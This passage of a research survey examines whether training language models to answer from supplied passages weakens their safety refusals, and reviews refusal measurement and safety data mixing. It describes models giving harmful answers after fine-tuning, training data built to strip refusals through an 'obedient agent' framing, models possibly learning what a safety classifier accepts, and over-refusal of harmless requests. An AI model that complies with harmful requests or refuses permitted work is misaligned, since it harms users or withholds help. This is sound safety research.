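1. They collected 30,295 facts about popular people and places from Wikidata, a public database, so that the models would probably know them. One chain runs from the footballer Bobby Moore to his country, the United Kingdom, and on to its head of state, Charles III.
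2. They altered one link or all of them. In the altered chain, Moore is a citizen of the United States, whose head of state is Željko Komšić.
3. GPT-4 wrote a description of each person or place that included the true fact, and a program then replaced the names.
4. They asked who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen, and wrote two replies from templates. The preferred reply follows the altered chain to Komšić, and the rejected reply follows the true chain to Charles III.

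The training then minimises the DPO loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where x is the altered passage and the question, y_w the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. The score s(y) shows how much more likely the model in training, π_θ, is to give a reply than the frozen original, π_ref. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour Komšić over Charles III more strongly than the original did.

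The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer. The supervised version was trained only on the preferred replies.

| Model | One altered fact: original | Supervised | Context-DPO | Every link altered: original | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 38.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 21.7% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 14.1% | 46.7% |
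| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 10.0% | 54.9% |

This behavior carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions, where the four tuned models gave the passage's answer about 94% of the time on average. They also improved on a task that requires reasoning from a changed fact stated by the user. With one worked example in the prompt, Mistral's accuracy on this task rose from 53.6% to 74.2%.

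Bi and colleagues checked for side effects using TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, with no passages in the prompt. Most scores moved by about a point or less, and the largest drop was 2.2 points. They concluded that the training does no harm to the models' other abilities and recommended it as a standard part of alignment. In their ethics statement, they describe the methods as designed to keep models from producing harmful or misleading information, but their main results include no tests on harmful requests.

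Their scoring also treats open disagreement as failure. A reply counts as following the passage only if it leaves out the original answer and does not deny the altered one. A model that wrote "The passage says Oslo, but the head office is in Delhi" would get no credit, although the reply is faithful in the sense that it openly says it departs from the document.

### Later methods

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, trained models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 synthetic questions, some paired with counterfactual passages. The model writes its reasoning, a full answer and a short answer. It earns one point if the short answer matches the reference, one if the full answer alone is enough for the model to reach the right short answer, and one for the correct format. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Bi and colleagues' altered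 passages rose from 58.2% to 80.9%. When the researchers used factual examples instead of counterfactual ones, average accuracy on short-answer tasks was 67.8% rather than 73.1%. The untuned model scored 51.9%, so most of the gain did not depend on contradicting the model's memory.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models to prefer answers that copy sentences directly from the passage. They used only 365 questions, with about five preference pairs each. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with counterfactual passages, their version of Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for Context-DPO and 71.4% for the method of Si and colleagues. They chose the training answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, none of which concerns harm.

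The rankings are unreliable. Si and colleagues also ran Context-DPO on Llama-3-8B, but it scored 37.5% on FaithEval, below the untuned model's 52.0%. The groups probably trained or prompted the model differently. Results for supervised fine-tuning also conflict. It barely helped in Bi and colleagues' experiments. *SFAD* (2026), which trains small models to draft text for larger ones, reports that supervised models kept relying on memory, while DPO made them rely more on the passage. But Si and colleagues found that supervised training on their own data raised accuracy on altered passages from 58.2% to 70.3%, close to Context-DPO's 72.9%.

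Some recent work trains models not to trust everything in the prompt. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, added plausible but wrong hints to 1,000 questions and found that GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 86.1%. They then trained two small models to prefer the correct answer whether the added text was misleading, correct, irrelevant or absent. For Qwen3-4B, the share of correct answers that became wrong after a misleading hint fell from 35.0% to 16.3%. They say their goal is correctness and that they are not studying a security setting.

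The table lists what these groups checked besides resistance to the wrong source. It includes *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), which fine-tuned models to combine a counterfactual premise with facts the models already knew.

| Study | Training | Side effect checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Supervised | Repeating false answers without a passage | Almost no change |
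| Bi and colleagues | DPO | Common misconceptions | Small changes in both directions |
| Si and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Factual answers without a passage | Maintained |
| Si and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Quality of long answers | Improved |
| Sun and colleagues | DPO | Accuracy with correct, irrelevant or no added text | Maintained or improved |
| Yamin and colleagues | Simple fine-tuning | Stored knowledge | Often degraded |

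None of these checks involves a harmful request. Most concern facts, and a model could keep every fact it knows and still become more willing to help with a crime.

### Why the habit might spread to refusals

Context-DPO trains a model to prefer the reply the prompt supports over the one the original model tends to give. The model could learn to report the passage's facts, or it could learn a broader rule of going along with the prompt. Both rules fit the data equally well, but refusing a request would violate the broader rule.

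Some evidence suggests that the broader rule corresponds to a direction in models' internal activations. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded four chat models' activations for questions with and without a contradicting passage, and used the average difference as the direction. Shifting the activations along it while a model ran changed whether the model answered from the passage or from its own knowledge. Qwen3-8B gave the passage's answer to 56.0% of the questions, up from 36.7%. Although the direction came only from factual conflicts, shifting activations along it also improved the use of retrieved documents, recall of long conversations and the following of explicit rules. If counterfactual training moves a model the same way, the model could become more compliant with instructions in general, including harmful ones. But Lou and colleagues did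 not change the weights, and none of the benchmarks they list tests refusals.

Training for one kind of answer has also changed how models respond in cases the designers didn't intend. When Si and colleagues rewarded only correct short answers, their model began copying fragments of the passage even when the task called for a full summary or explanation. Its score for the quality of long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5 after training. They fixed this by also rewarding the full answer. Sun and colleagues found that DPO on misleading hints alone made Llama-3.2-3B much less accurate when the added text was correct, and they fixed this by adding examples with correct, irrelevant or no added text. Neither fix covers harmful requests, and none of the training sets described here includes any.

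An example from Si and colleagues shows how training made the model readier to answer. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the original Qwen-2.5-7B replied that the passages did not mention it. The trained model found a television episode in the passages in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and gave that as the likely answer. The trained model read the passages better, and the researchers count this as an improvement. With the same persistence, it would answer a harmful question by piecing together documents that only touch on the subject.

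### Why it might not

Training on counterfactual data changes which fact the model reports, not whether it should help. The question about Bobby Moore is harmless with either answer, and the original model would have answered it. The danger in a harmful request usually lies in the question, and none of these examples teaches the model to ignore that danger. Wang and colleagues reason that safety weakens when training turns refusals into answers, whereas these examples replace one answer with another.

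A more technical reason comes from the DPO loss. The logarithm of a reply's probability is a sum with one term for each token. In the Bobby Moore example, both replies open with the same words, so the terms for those words cancel in the loss. The pair therefore doesn't directly train the first tokens, where Qi, Panda and colleagues found that most safety training has its effect. Training could still change the openings indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for every token. Supervised training on a bare "Oslo" does train the first tokens directly, and so do preference pairs whose replies begin differently, as copied and paraphrased answers often will.

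Studies of models' internals partly support the view that different kinds of refusal are separate. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals from safety training have a different structure in a model's activations from refusals in general contexts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals over missing knowledge with refusals over harm, and finds that pushing a model towards one or the other changes the reason it gives. Training a model out of saying "the passages do not mention it" might then leave its safety refusals alone. But the separation is incomplete, since pushing Llama models towards either kind of refusal made them refuse much more on both kinds of prompt. Because a single direction in the activations is enough to suppress safety refusals, a small accidental shift along it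 could have a large effect on them.

Giving the prompt more weight could even make a model safer, because a deployed assistant's prompt often contains safety instructions. Lou and colleagues found that the direction that favours passages also improves rule following. A model that gives the prompt more weight might follow "do not give medical dosages" more reliably, but it might also be more likely to follow a user's attempts to get around that instruction.

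DPO on matched pairs about trivia seems less likely to cause a general loss of refusal than supervised training on short answers or reinforcement learning that gives no reward for refusing. When a harmful request comes with no passage, a model that has learned to defer to documents has nothing to defer to. Deferring conflicts with refusing when a passage contains the harmful answer. The untuned models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested already answered many more harmful questions in that situation, and a model trained to prefer the passage over its own inclination would plausibly answer even more.

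Counterfactual training also creates a risk that refusal tests would miss. If a hospital's guideline contains a typing error that multiplies a safe dose by ten, a model trained this way would report the dose as written, whereas the original model might have detected the error. Refusal tests would miss this because a question about the dose is legitimate, and refusing to answer it would be wrong.

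## Measuring refusals in a model trained to answer only from its documents

Many safety tests sort responses into refusals and harmful answers. A model trained to answer only from its documents often replies instead that the documents do not contain the answer. If a test counts these replies as refusals, training can appear to have made the model safer even when the model has become less likely to refuse requests because they are harmful.

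### What a keyword detector counts

The simplest way to count refusals is to search each response for typical phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses twelve, including "I cannot" and "I'm unable to", and counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of them. This method counts "I cannot find this in the documents" as a refusal, even if the model then gives dangerous instructions from memory. Only the paper's second measure, a safety classifier, could detect those instructions.

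"The documents do not contain the answer" matches nothing on the list of refusal phrases. Two tuned models that behave identically could therefore get very different refusal rates because their developers chose different wording to say that the answer is missing. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses a longer list that includes "I do not" and "I don't", but has people review the responses afterwards. Without that review, pattern matching can overcount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a pattern matcher labelled 50.0% of responses as refusals, a higher share than human annotators did, and agreed with their majority vote 80.0% of the time.

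Researchers on grounded answering often use "refusal" to mean a response in which the model says it can't answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) tells a model to reply with only a code for the problem when the search results can't support an answer. A high score on such a test shows that the model is careful with evidence rather than cautious about harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds of refusal, sorting 8,650 refusals from public training data into "should not" categories, such as privacy, and "cannot" categories, such as missing context. More than a quarter of the refusals got more than one label, and a single response can belong to both groups.

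### Training a model to report missing evidence

Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with PPO on questions that require several Wikipedia passages. Some prompts contained the right passages, some added distractors, and some contained only distractors. In the last case, the correct answer was the fixed string "NO-RES". The reward for a response y to a question q was

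$$R = \lambda_{\text{rel}}\big(\mathrm{Rel}(q,r) - \max_{d}\mathrm{Rel}(q,d)\big) + \lambda_{\text{align}}\,g(q,y) + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{fmt}}$$

Rel is a ranking model's score for how relevant a text is to the question, r is the model's written reasoning, and d stands for each supplied document. The first term is positive only if the reasoning is more relevant than every individual document, which encourages the model to combine information from several documents. The function g scores general quality, and R_fmt rewards the required layout. R_correct adds points for a correct answer and subtracts the same number for a wrong one, and this number grows from 3 to 7 during training. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the original.

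The table gives averages over four test sets, two of them biomedical. The middle column is a version trained without the relevance term.

| Measure | Original | No relevance term | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "NO-RES", answer missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Correct answers, right passages only | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Correct answers, distractors added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
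| Wrong "NO-RES", right passages only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrong "NO-RES", distractors added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

The full method made the model better at recognising missing evidence and at answering. It also nearly tripled the share of answerable questions that the model declined when given only the right passages. On StrategyQA, where the evidence is often implicit, that share rose from 9.2% to 54.6%. Rajapakse and de Rijke accept these extra refusals because an unsupported answer can be worse than none in fields such as medicine.

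The experiments did not include harmful requests, but the results suggest two problems for anyone who tests them. The tuned model might answer "NO-RES" to a harmful question even when the passage holds the answer, simply because it declines too often. And "NO-RES" matches none of the phrases on the keyword lists, so a detector would not count these responses as refusals.

Inability training could also produce some real safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* trained models to refuse harmful requests and then to decline questions they couldn't answer. These models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy, as if they had learned to decline more of everything. The paper also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. A classifier trained to recognise harmful requests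 separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained to recognise unanswerable questions separated harmful requests from harmless ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that inability training carries over to safety less than safety training carries over to inability, although reading activations doesn't show what training would do.

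### How a tuned model can look safer

The next table uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 harmful questions before and after fine-tuning it to answer only from its documents, both times first with unrelated documents and then with a passage that contains the answer.

| Invented example | Safety refusals | Inability responses | Harmful answers | Keyword "refusal" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
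| Original, unrelated documents | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% |
| Tuned, unrelated documents | 15 | 80 | 5 | 95% |
| Original, passage with the answer | 60 | 2 | 38 | 62% |
| Tuned, passage with the answer | 15 | 5 | 80 | 20% |

When the retrieved documents are unrelated to the request, fine-tuning raises the refusal rate measured by keyword from 80% to 95% and lowers the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 5%. Both measures improve even though safety refusals fall from 70% to 15%, so replacing the keyword detector with a harm judge would not reveal the problem. When a passage supplies the answer, fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful answers from 38% to 80%.

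A developer could make the same mistake when testing the tuned model without documents, if it has learned to reply that it has nothing to answer from.

### Chance, temperature and the choice of data

Even with correct labels, one tuned model gives an uncertain estimate. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, on 440 harmful requests. Results differed by up to nine points between random seeds, and they also varied within a single model. When the same requests were put to one tuned model five times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each token partly random, the share it fulfilled generally varied more than it did for the original model. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, a tuned Llama scolded the user on one run and wrote racist abuse on another.

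Temperature had an inconsistent effect. The tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, where the output has no deliberate randomness, but the ranges overlapped, so a researcher who trained only one model could have found the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. Unlike the open models, it became less harmful after training on Alpaca or Dolly. The service logged a safety check on the finished model, and the researchers suspect that other safeguards act during or after training, so results from such a service can't isolate the effect of the training data.

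Fraser and colleagues used equal numbers of Alpaca and Dolly examples, but equal numbers don't guarantee equal amounts of training. Dolly's examples are longer, and tuning GPT-4o-mini on them cost $37.95, compared with $17.42 for Alpaca. Adding passages to the prompts would widen this kind of gap, so a fair comparison has to match the number of weight updates and the length of the target answers.

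The judge counted some harmless replies as fulfilled requests. In one case, a user asked for insults for a relative who had voted for the other party, and one tuned model replied with a vague remark about the economy.

The nine-point spread gives a rough idea of how many models an experiment needs. If that spread were typical, and a researcher averaged five seeds for each of two data sets, a difference of less than about six points between the averages could be due to chance.

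### Judging safety by what the model can still do

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should choose training settings by task accuracy, as developers do, and then measure safety. They fine-tuned four models on five data sets with four LoRA settings each and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks, using Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

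One data set was BoolQ, where each prompt included the passage and the target answer was "True" or "False". This is supervised tuning to answer from a supplied passage, and harmfulness was measured before and after it. The table compares each original model with its most accurate tuned version. The harmful questions came without passages, so the change in the last two columns is the effect of training when no documents are supplied.

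| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.1% | 87.3% | 9.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 90.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.2% | 90.1% | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 91.3% | 6.8% | 7.1% |

Harmfulness rates rose in the two Llama models, barely changed in Qwen3-8B and fell sharply in Qwen3-4B. These rates are hard to interpret because some models could no longer write a normal reply. When a user claimed to have killed a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence, a Llama-3.1-8B tuned on BoolQ answered "FALSE", which is neither a refusal nor help. The fall in Qwen3-4B may therefore reflect shorter replies more than better judgment.

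The judge can also label harmless replies as unsafe. After Qwen3-8B was tuned on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers, its judged harmful-response rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but Llama Guard was flagging many meaningless one-letter replies as unsafe. To detect this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a reference language model assigns a text low probability, and found that the judged harm rate rose with it. They recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores.

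Their results also depended on the benchmark and the judge. Tuning Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics made it less harmful on one set of requests and more harmful on another. After tuning on Alpaca, models' compliance rates were generally higher than the share of their responses that Llama Guard flagged. For the smallest model, these two rates often moved in opposite directions.

A repair method can seem more effective than it is if it also makes a model's replies more coherent. SafeLoRA corrects later weight updates using the difference between a model's weights before and after its developer's safety training. On BoolQ, its safest version cut Llama-3.2-1B's harmful-response rate from 17.1% to 12.8% and lowered accuracy by about two points. SafeLoRA also made the Llama models' replies more coherent, so some of the drop in harmful responses may have occurred because the judge had more readable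 text to score.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the training task. For a document assistant, each request would be a harmful question about a supplied passage, written in the training template.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start from a chat model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, that reliably refuses harmful questions and still refuses often enough when a passage contains the answer for a drop to be measurable. Researchers would fine-tune it on four datasets built from the same harmless questions, with full-sentence answers so that the model keeps writing normally.

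| Training set | What the model sees | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without passages | The question | The correct answer |
| With passages | The question and supporting passages | The same answer |
| With unanswerable questions | As above, but some prompts lack the evidence | An inability response for those prompts |
| With counterfactual contexts | As above, but some passages are altered | The altered answer for those prompts |

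Each training set would come in two versions, with and without safety examples, and training on any of the eight would use the same number of weight updates. Running each with five random seeds would produce 40 tuned models, in addition to the original. The researchers would also record how many training prompts the original model refuses, because training on those prompts could weaken refusals by itself.

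Researchers would test every model with no document, a random one, an on-topic one without the answer, and one that contains the answer, as *RAG-Safety-Bench* does. The instruction should stay the same in all four conditions and let the model use its own knowledge when the documents don't help. Otherwise, models given a random document would mostly say they can't answer. Each harmful question also needs a harmless counterpart, to show how often a model declines needlessly. Maskey and colleagues found that retrieved passages alone can cause such refusals. With 346 questions of each kind and one response per test, the total across all models is about 113,000 responses.

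Scoring would follow the scheme in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that an image can't answer. It gives each response one main label, separates refusals based on missing evidence from other kinds, and flags any response that mixes refusal with an attempt to answer. Here the labels would be safety refusal, inability response, harmful answer, harmless answer and unusable text. The same study counts how many individual items move from one label to another:

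$$T_{u \to v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y_i = u \ \text{and}\ y'_i = v\,\big]$$

For this experiment, yᵢ would be the label of the original model's response to question i, and y′ᵢ the label of the tuned model's response in the same document condition. The sum counts the questions whose label changed from u to v. Changes from safety refusal to inability response would therefore be counted separately from changes to harmful answer, a distinction that totals can hide.

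The judge should see the question and the response but not the documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* reports that showing documents to five judges changed an average of 8.4% of their verdicts on the same responses. Of 150 changes checked by hand, 64% went from right to wrong. The least stable judge was GPT-OSS-20B, which Zhan and colleagues used for their search agents. For four of the five judges, relevant documents changed more verdicts than random ones, which would bias the comparison between document conditions. People should also check a sample of labels from every training set, since a judge may handle one model's style of reply better than another's.

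If the tuned models matched the original in every document condition, any loss of refusals would come from the documents. If training with and without passages caused the same loss, benign fine-tuning in general would explain it. A larger loss from training on counterfactual contexts than on ordinary passages would suggest that learning to defer to documents weakens refusals. The result most specific to grounding tuning would be a model that still refuses requests made without a passage but gives harmful answers more often than the original when a passage supplies them.

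## Mixing safety examples into the training data

Grounding data contain almost no refusals. Safety data mixing adds harmful requests with safe responses to the fine-tuning data, so that the model keeps practising refusal while it learns the new task. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They turned harmful prompts from a public collection into 2,483 instructions and had a language model write safe responses. Adding a few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the training data, made the tuned models much less harmful and hardly affected their other abilities. Adding too many made the models start refusing harmless requests.

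Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that the benefit grows with the number of examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus random samples from the same safety set. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to an estimated 58% of a set of adversarial prompts. The rate was 50.7% with 50 safety examples, 27.4% with 150, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000. The model seems to be the version without chat training, so the safety examples may have taught refusal more than preserved it.

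Results vary widely across other combinations of safety data and task data. In some, refusals return when safety examples make up just 1% of the training data. In others, a 50% share has almost no effect, or leaves the tuned model more harmful than it would have been with no safety data. The form and content of the safety examples matter more than their number.

### Matching the format of the task

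Eiras and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety examples fail when they look different from the task data, because the model can learn to refuse in one format and comply in the other. Their method, Paraphrase, gives a second language model four examples of the developer's data, a harmful instruction, and its safe response. The second model rewrites the instruction in the style of the examples and keeps the content of the response. The developer then mixes the rewritten examples into the training data.

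The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat, mostly with data deliberately altered to weaken refusals. One alteration added text that casts the model as an absolutely obedient agent. Another turned each question into a command with a fully worded reply, and a third did both. The table gives harmful-response rates on 520 direct commands after training on PIQA, a dataset of everyday physical problems, with safety data mixed in at 50%.

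| Format of the PIQA data | No safety data | Unmatched examples | 100 longest examples | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obedient agent | 8.27% | 25.19% | 17.50% | 0.19% |
| Commands | 64.42% | 42.88% | 35.00% | 0.19% |
| Commands and obedient agent | 79.81% | 77.12% | 72.88% | 0.19% |

When rewritten examples made up only 1% of the training data, the rate usually stayed below 5%. With the most damaging format, neither of the other methods got the rate below 40% at any share up to 50%.

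The gains come almost entirely from the altered data, because ordinary task data had caused no loss of refusal in these experiments. On ordinary data, Paraphrase was the weaker method. Eiras and colleagues also tested harmful requests phrased as questions, and the original model answered 19% of them. After training on ordinary PIQA, HellaSwag and MMLU data, the model answered 3%, 0% and 3% with unmatched safety examples and 11%, 19% and 9% with rewritten ones. This may be because the unmatched examples looked more like the test questions.

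*DataRx* is a fairer test because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained on ordinary data at a learning rate high enough to weaken refusals. They added one safety example from Aegis, a public safety set, for every 100 task examples. Averaged over seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B's harmful-response rate was 20.24% without safety data, 7.50% with random Aegis examples and 6.07% with Paraphrase. Paraphrase also beat random examples for Qwen2.5-7B (9.59% against 13.77%) and Mistral-7B (30.14% against 37.77%). Matching the format therefore helps on ordinary data too, but much less than on data built to break refusals.

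Eiras and colleagues found small accuracy losses on ordinary data. With Paraphrase, accuracy fell from 81.18% to 80.58% on PIQA and from 93.63% to 91.93% on HellaSwag. The drop was larger on PIQA questions turned into commands, from 75.67% to 63.93%. They also measured over-refusal with 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. The original model refused 78% of them. All the tuned models refused fewer, but those trained with Paraphrase usually refused more than those trained with other safety data.

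### A safety example for a document assistant

To match grounding data, a safety example needs passages as well as the right layout. The table compares a matched example with the Oberoi question and with an ordinary safety example.

| Part | Grounding example | Unmatched safety example | Matched safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer from the documents | None | Answer from the documents |
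| Passages | The two Oberoi passages | None | A security bulletin about a flaw in hotel door locks, and an unrelated passage |
| Request | In what city is the company's head office? | How can I break into a hotel room? | How could I use this flaw to get into another guest's room? |
| Target | Delhi | A refusal | A refusal that mentions burglary and suggests reporting the flaw to the hotel |

When a safety example pairs a harmful question with a bulletin about hotel locks, the bulletin has to contain the answer. Otherwise it would also be correct to respond that the answer isn't there, and the model could learn to decline because evidence is missing. For the same reason, the target response should say that it is refusing because of the harm. A developer would also want to include harmless questions about the same bulletin, such as which locks the hotel should replace, with answers taken from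 the text. Without them, the model could learn to refuse whenever a passage looks sensitive, which would reduce faithfulness.

Paraphrase alone wouldn't produce safety examples that include retrieved passages. Its rewriting prompt contains a harmful instruction and a safe response but no document, so the model doing the rewriting would have to invent the passages. An and colleagues found that ordinary searches rarely return a passage with a harmful answer, so searching for real ones is slow. It would be more efficient to start from a document and write a harmful question about it, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser did for their benchmark. Eiras and colleagues tried safety data mixing on three data sets, none of which includes passages.

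### Examples that the model gets wrong

Pham and colleagues sorted safety examples into four types, by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response refused or complied. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most. They then drew refusals evenly from different categories of harm. With 150 examples, the rate of unsafe responses was 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for randomly chosen examples. With 1,000, the rates were 6.3% and 7.1%, so selection mattered mainly when there were few examples. In the abstract, they claim a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but the result that matches it used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of the 20,000 training examples.

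Refusal examples seem to work best when the original model would have answered the request. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues sorted harmful prompts by whether each model refused them or answered unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the prompts differed. Each of the three models was less harmful after training on the prompts it had answered unsafely than after training on those it had refused. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, refusals weakened most when training made the model answer prompts it would have refused.

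The DataRx method turns this finding into a score. It averages the model's internal representations of 100 harmful requests with refusals and of 100 with harmful answers. This gives a refusal centre C_r and a compliance centre C_c at each layer of the network. For an example d with representation h(d) at layer l, the refusal score is

$$s^{l}(d) = \cos\big(h^{l}(d), C_r^{l}\big) - \cos\big(h^{l}(d), C_c^{l}\big)$$

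where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A candidate safety example then gets the score

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[s^{l}(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - s^{l}(x, y_{\text{orig}})\Big]$$

where x is the harmful request, y_safe the response in the safety set, y_orig the model's own response and L the number of layers. The score is high when the supplied response is a clear refusal and the model's own response is not. With the highest-scoring 1% from Aegis, Llama-3-8B's average harmful-response rate was 4.31%, compared with 7.50% for random examples.

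Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, reached a similar conclusion with safety examples that the model writes itself. Companies rarely publish the data they used for safety training, so GR-SAP tries to approximate it. The prompt tells the model that it once refused a request in one of 38 areas, such as theft or self-harm, and asks it to repeat the request. The model produces 512 requests per area and responds to each. Software removes near-duplicates, off-topic requests and text that looks like noise. A safety classifier, WildGuard, flags unsafe responses, and the model replaces them after a further prompt that calls the request harmful and asks for a refusal. The process takes about 13 minutes on one high-end processor.

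For Llama-3-8B, nearly all the benefit came from replacing unsafe responses with refusals. The model's average harmful-response rate was 6.28% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in the unprocessed examples lowered it to 5.91%, and removing the unsafe ones lowered it to 4.99%. Keeping the difficult requests but replacing their unsafe responses lowered it to 0.58%.

Some of those replacements may teach over-refusal. Fang and colleagues' example of an unsafe response is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a user's crime novel, which many people would consider harmless. They did not measure how often their models refused harmless requests. They also used WildGuard to score the final tests, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that classifier accepts.

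### Safety data that make a model less safe

Mixing in BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, made most models more harmful in both DataRx and GR-SAP. The table compares BeaverTails with Aegis and with each study's own method, averaged over the training tasks. DataRx mixed in 1% safety data and GR-SAP mixed in 10%. The studies also used different harmful requests and judges, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

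| Study and model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataRx, Llama-3-8B | 20.24% | 7.50% | 59.23% | 4.31% |
| DataRx, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.06% | 13.77% | 50.08% | 4.64% |
| DataRx, Mistral-7B | 78.75% | 37.77% | 88.31% | 29.96% |
| GR-SAP, Llama-3-8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| GR-SAP, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| GR-SAP, Mistral-7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |
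| GR-SAP, OLMo-2-7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |

Many BeaverTails responses that people labelled safe are not refusals. In one example from the DataRx paper, the prompt is a request for ways to slip an insect into someone's food, and the response in the safety set is a friendly suggestion. Training on this pair teaches the model to answer a request it had refused. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite harmful BeaverTails responses as refusals, and the rewritten set lowered the rate of unsafe responses at every size they tested.

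Mixing in Aegis examples made OLMo-2 slightly more harmful. The model's refusals were already strong, and adding weaker ones from an outside dataset could dilute them. A developer should therefore test a mixture before relying on it, even if the same safety data worked on another model. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. For Llama-3-8B trained with DataRx examples from BeaverTails, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report an average rate of 13.70% in one table and 17.19% in another.

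### How large a share to add

Fang and colleagues treat the share of safety data as a weight in the training objective. If r is the share of safety examples in the mixture, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[-\log P_{\theta'}(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{safety}}\big[-\log P_{\theta'}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

where θ′ stands for the weights in training. The second term is what ordinary grounding tuning lacks, because it penalises the model when a safe response to a harmful request becomes less likely. Fang and colleagues recommend r = 0.1, which makes λ one ninth. In a training set of 10,000 examples, 1,000 would be safety examples and 9,000 would be task examples. The total stays fixed, so the developer gives up 1,000 task examples. Adding 1,000 safety examples to 10,000 task examples would give a share of only 9.1%.

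Fang and colleagues' theoretical bound on the loss of safety shrinks as λ grows, which suggests that more safety data should help. In practice, harm usually rose again as the share of safety data approached 30%. For Llama-3-8B trained on GSM8K, the harmful-response rate on one set of jailbreaks was 0.86% with a 10% share and 8.07% with 30%. They suggest that too much added data introduces noise, but they did not test this. At the 10% share, most task accuracies fell by less than a point, though Mistral lost about nine points on WinoGrande, where results varied widely between runs.

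Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of safety examples while training on GSM8K. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced harm, but adding more sometimes raised it. With random BeaverTails examples, the models became more harmful as the share grew. Safer models generally refused more of the harmless questions from XSTest. Pham and colleagues also found more over-refusal, and smaller safety gains, as they added examples. Both groups show over-refusal only in graphs, so the exact amount at a given share is hard to state.

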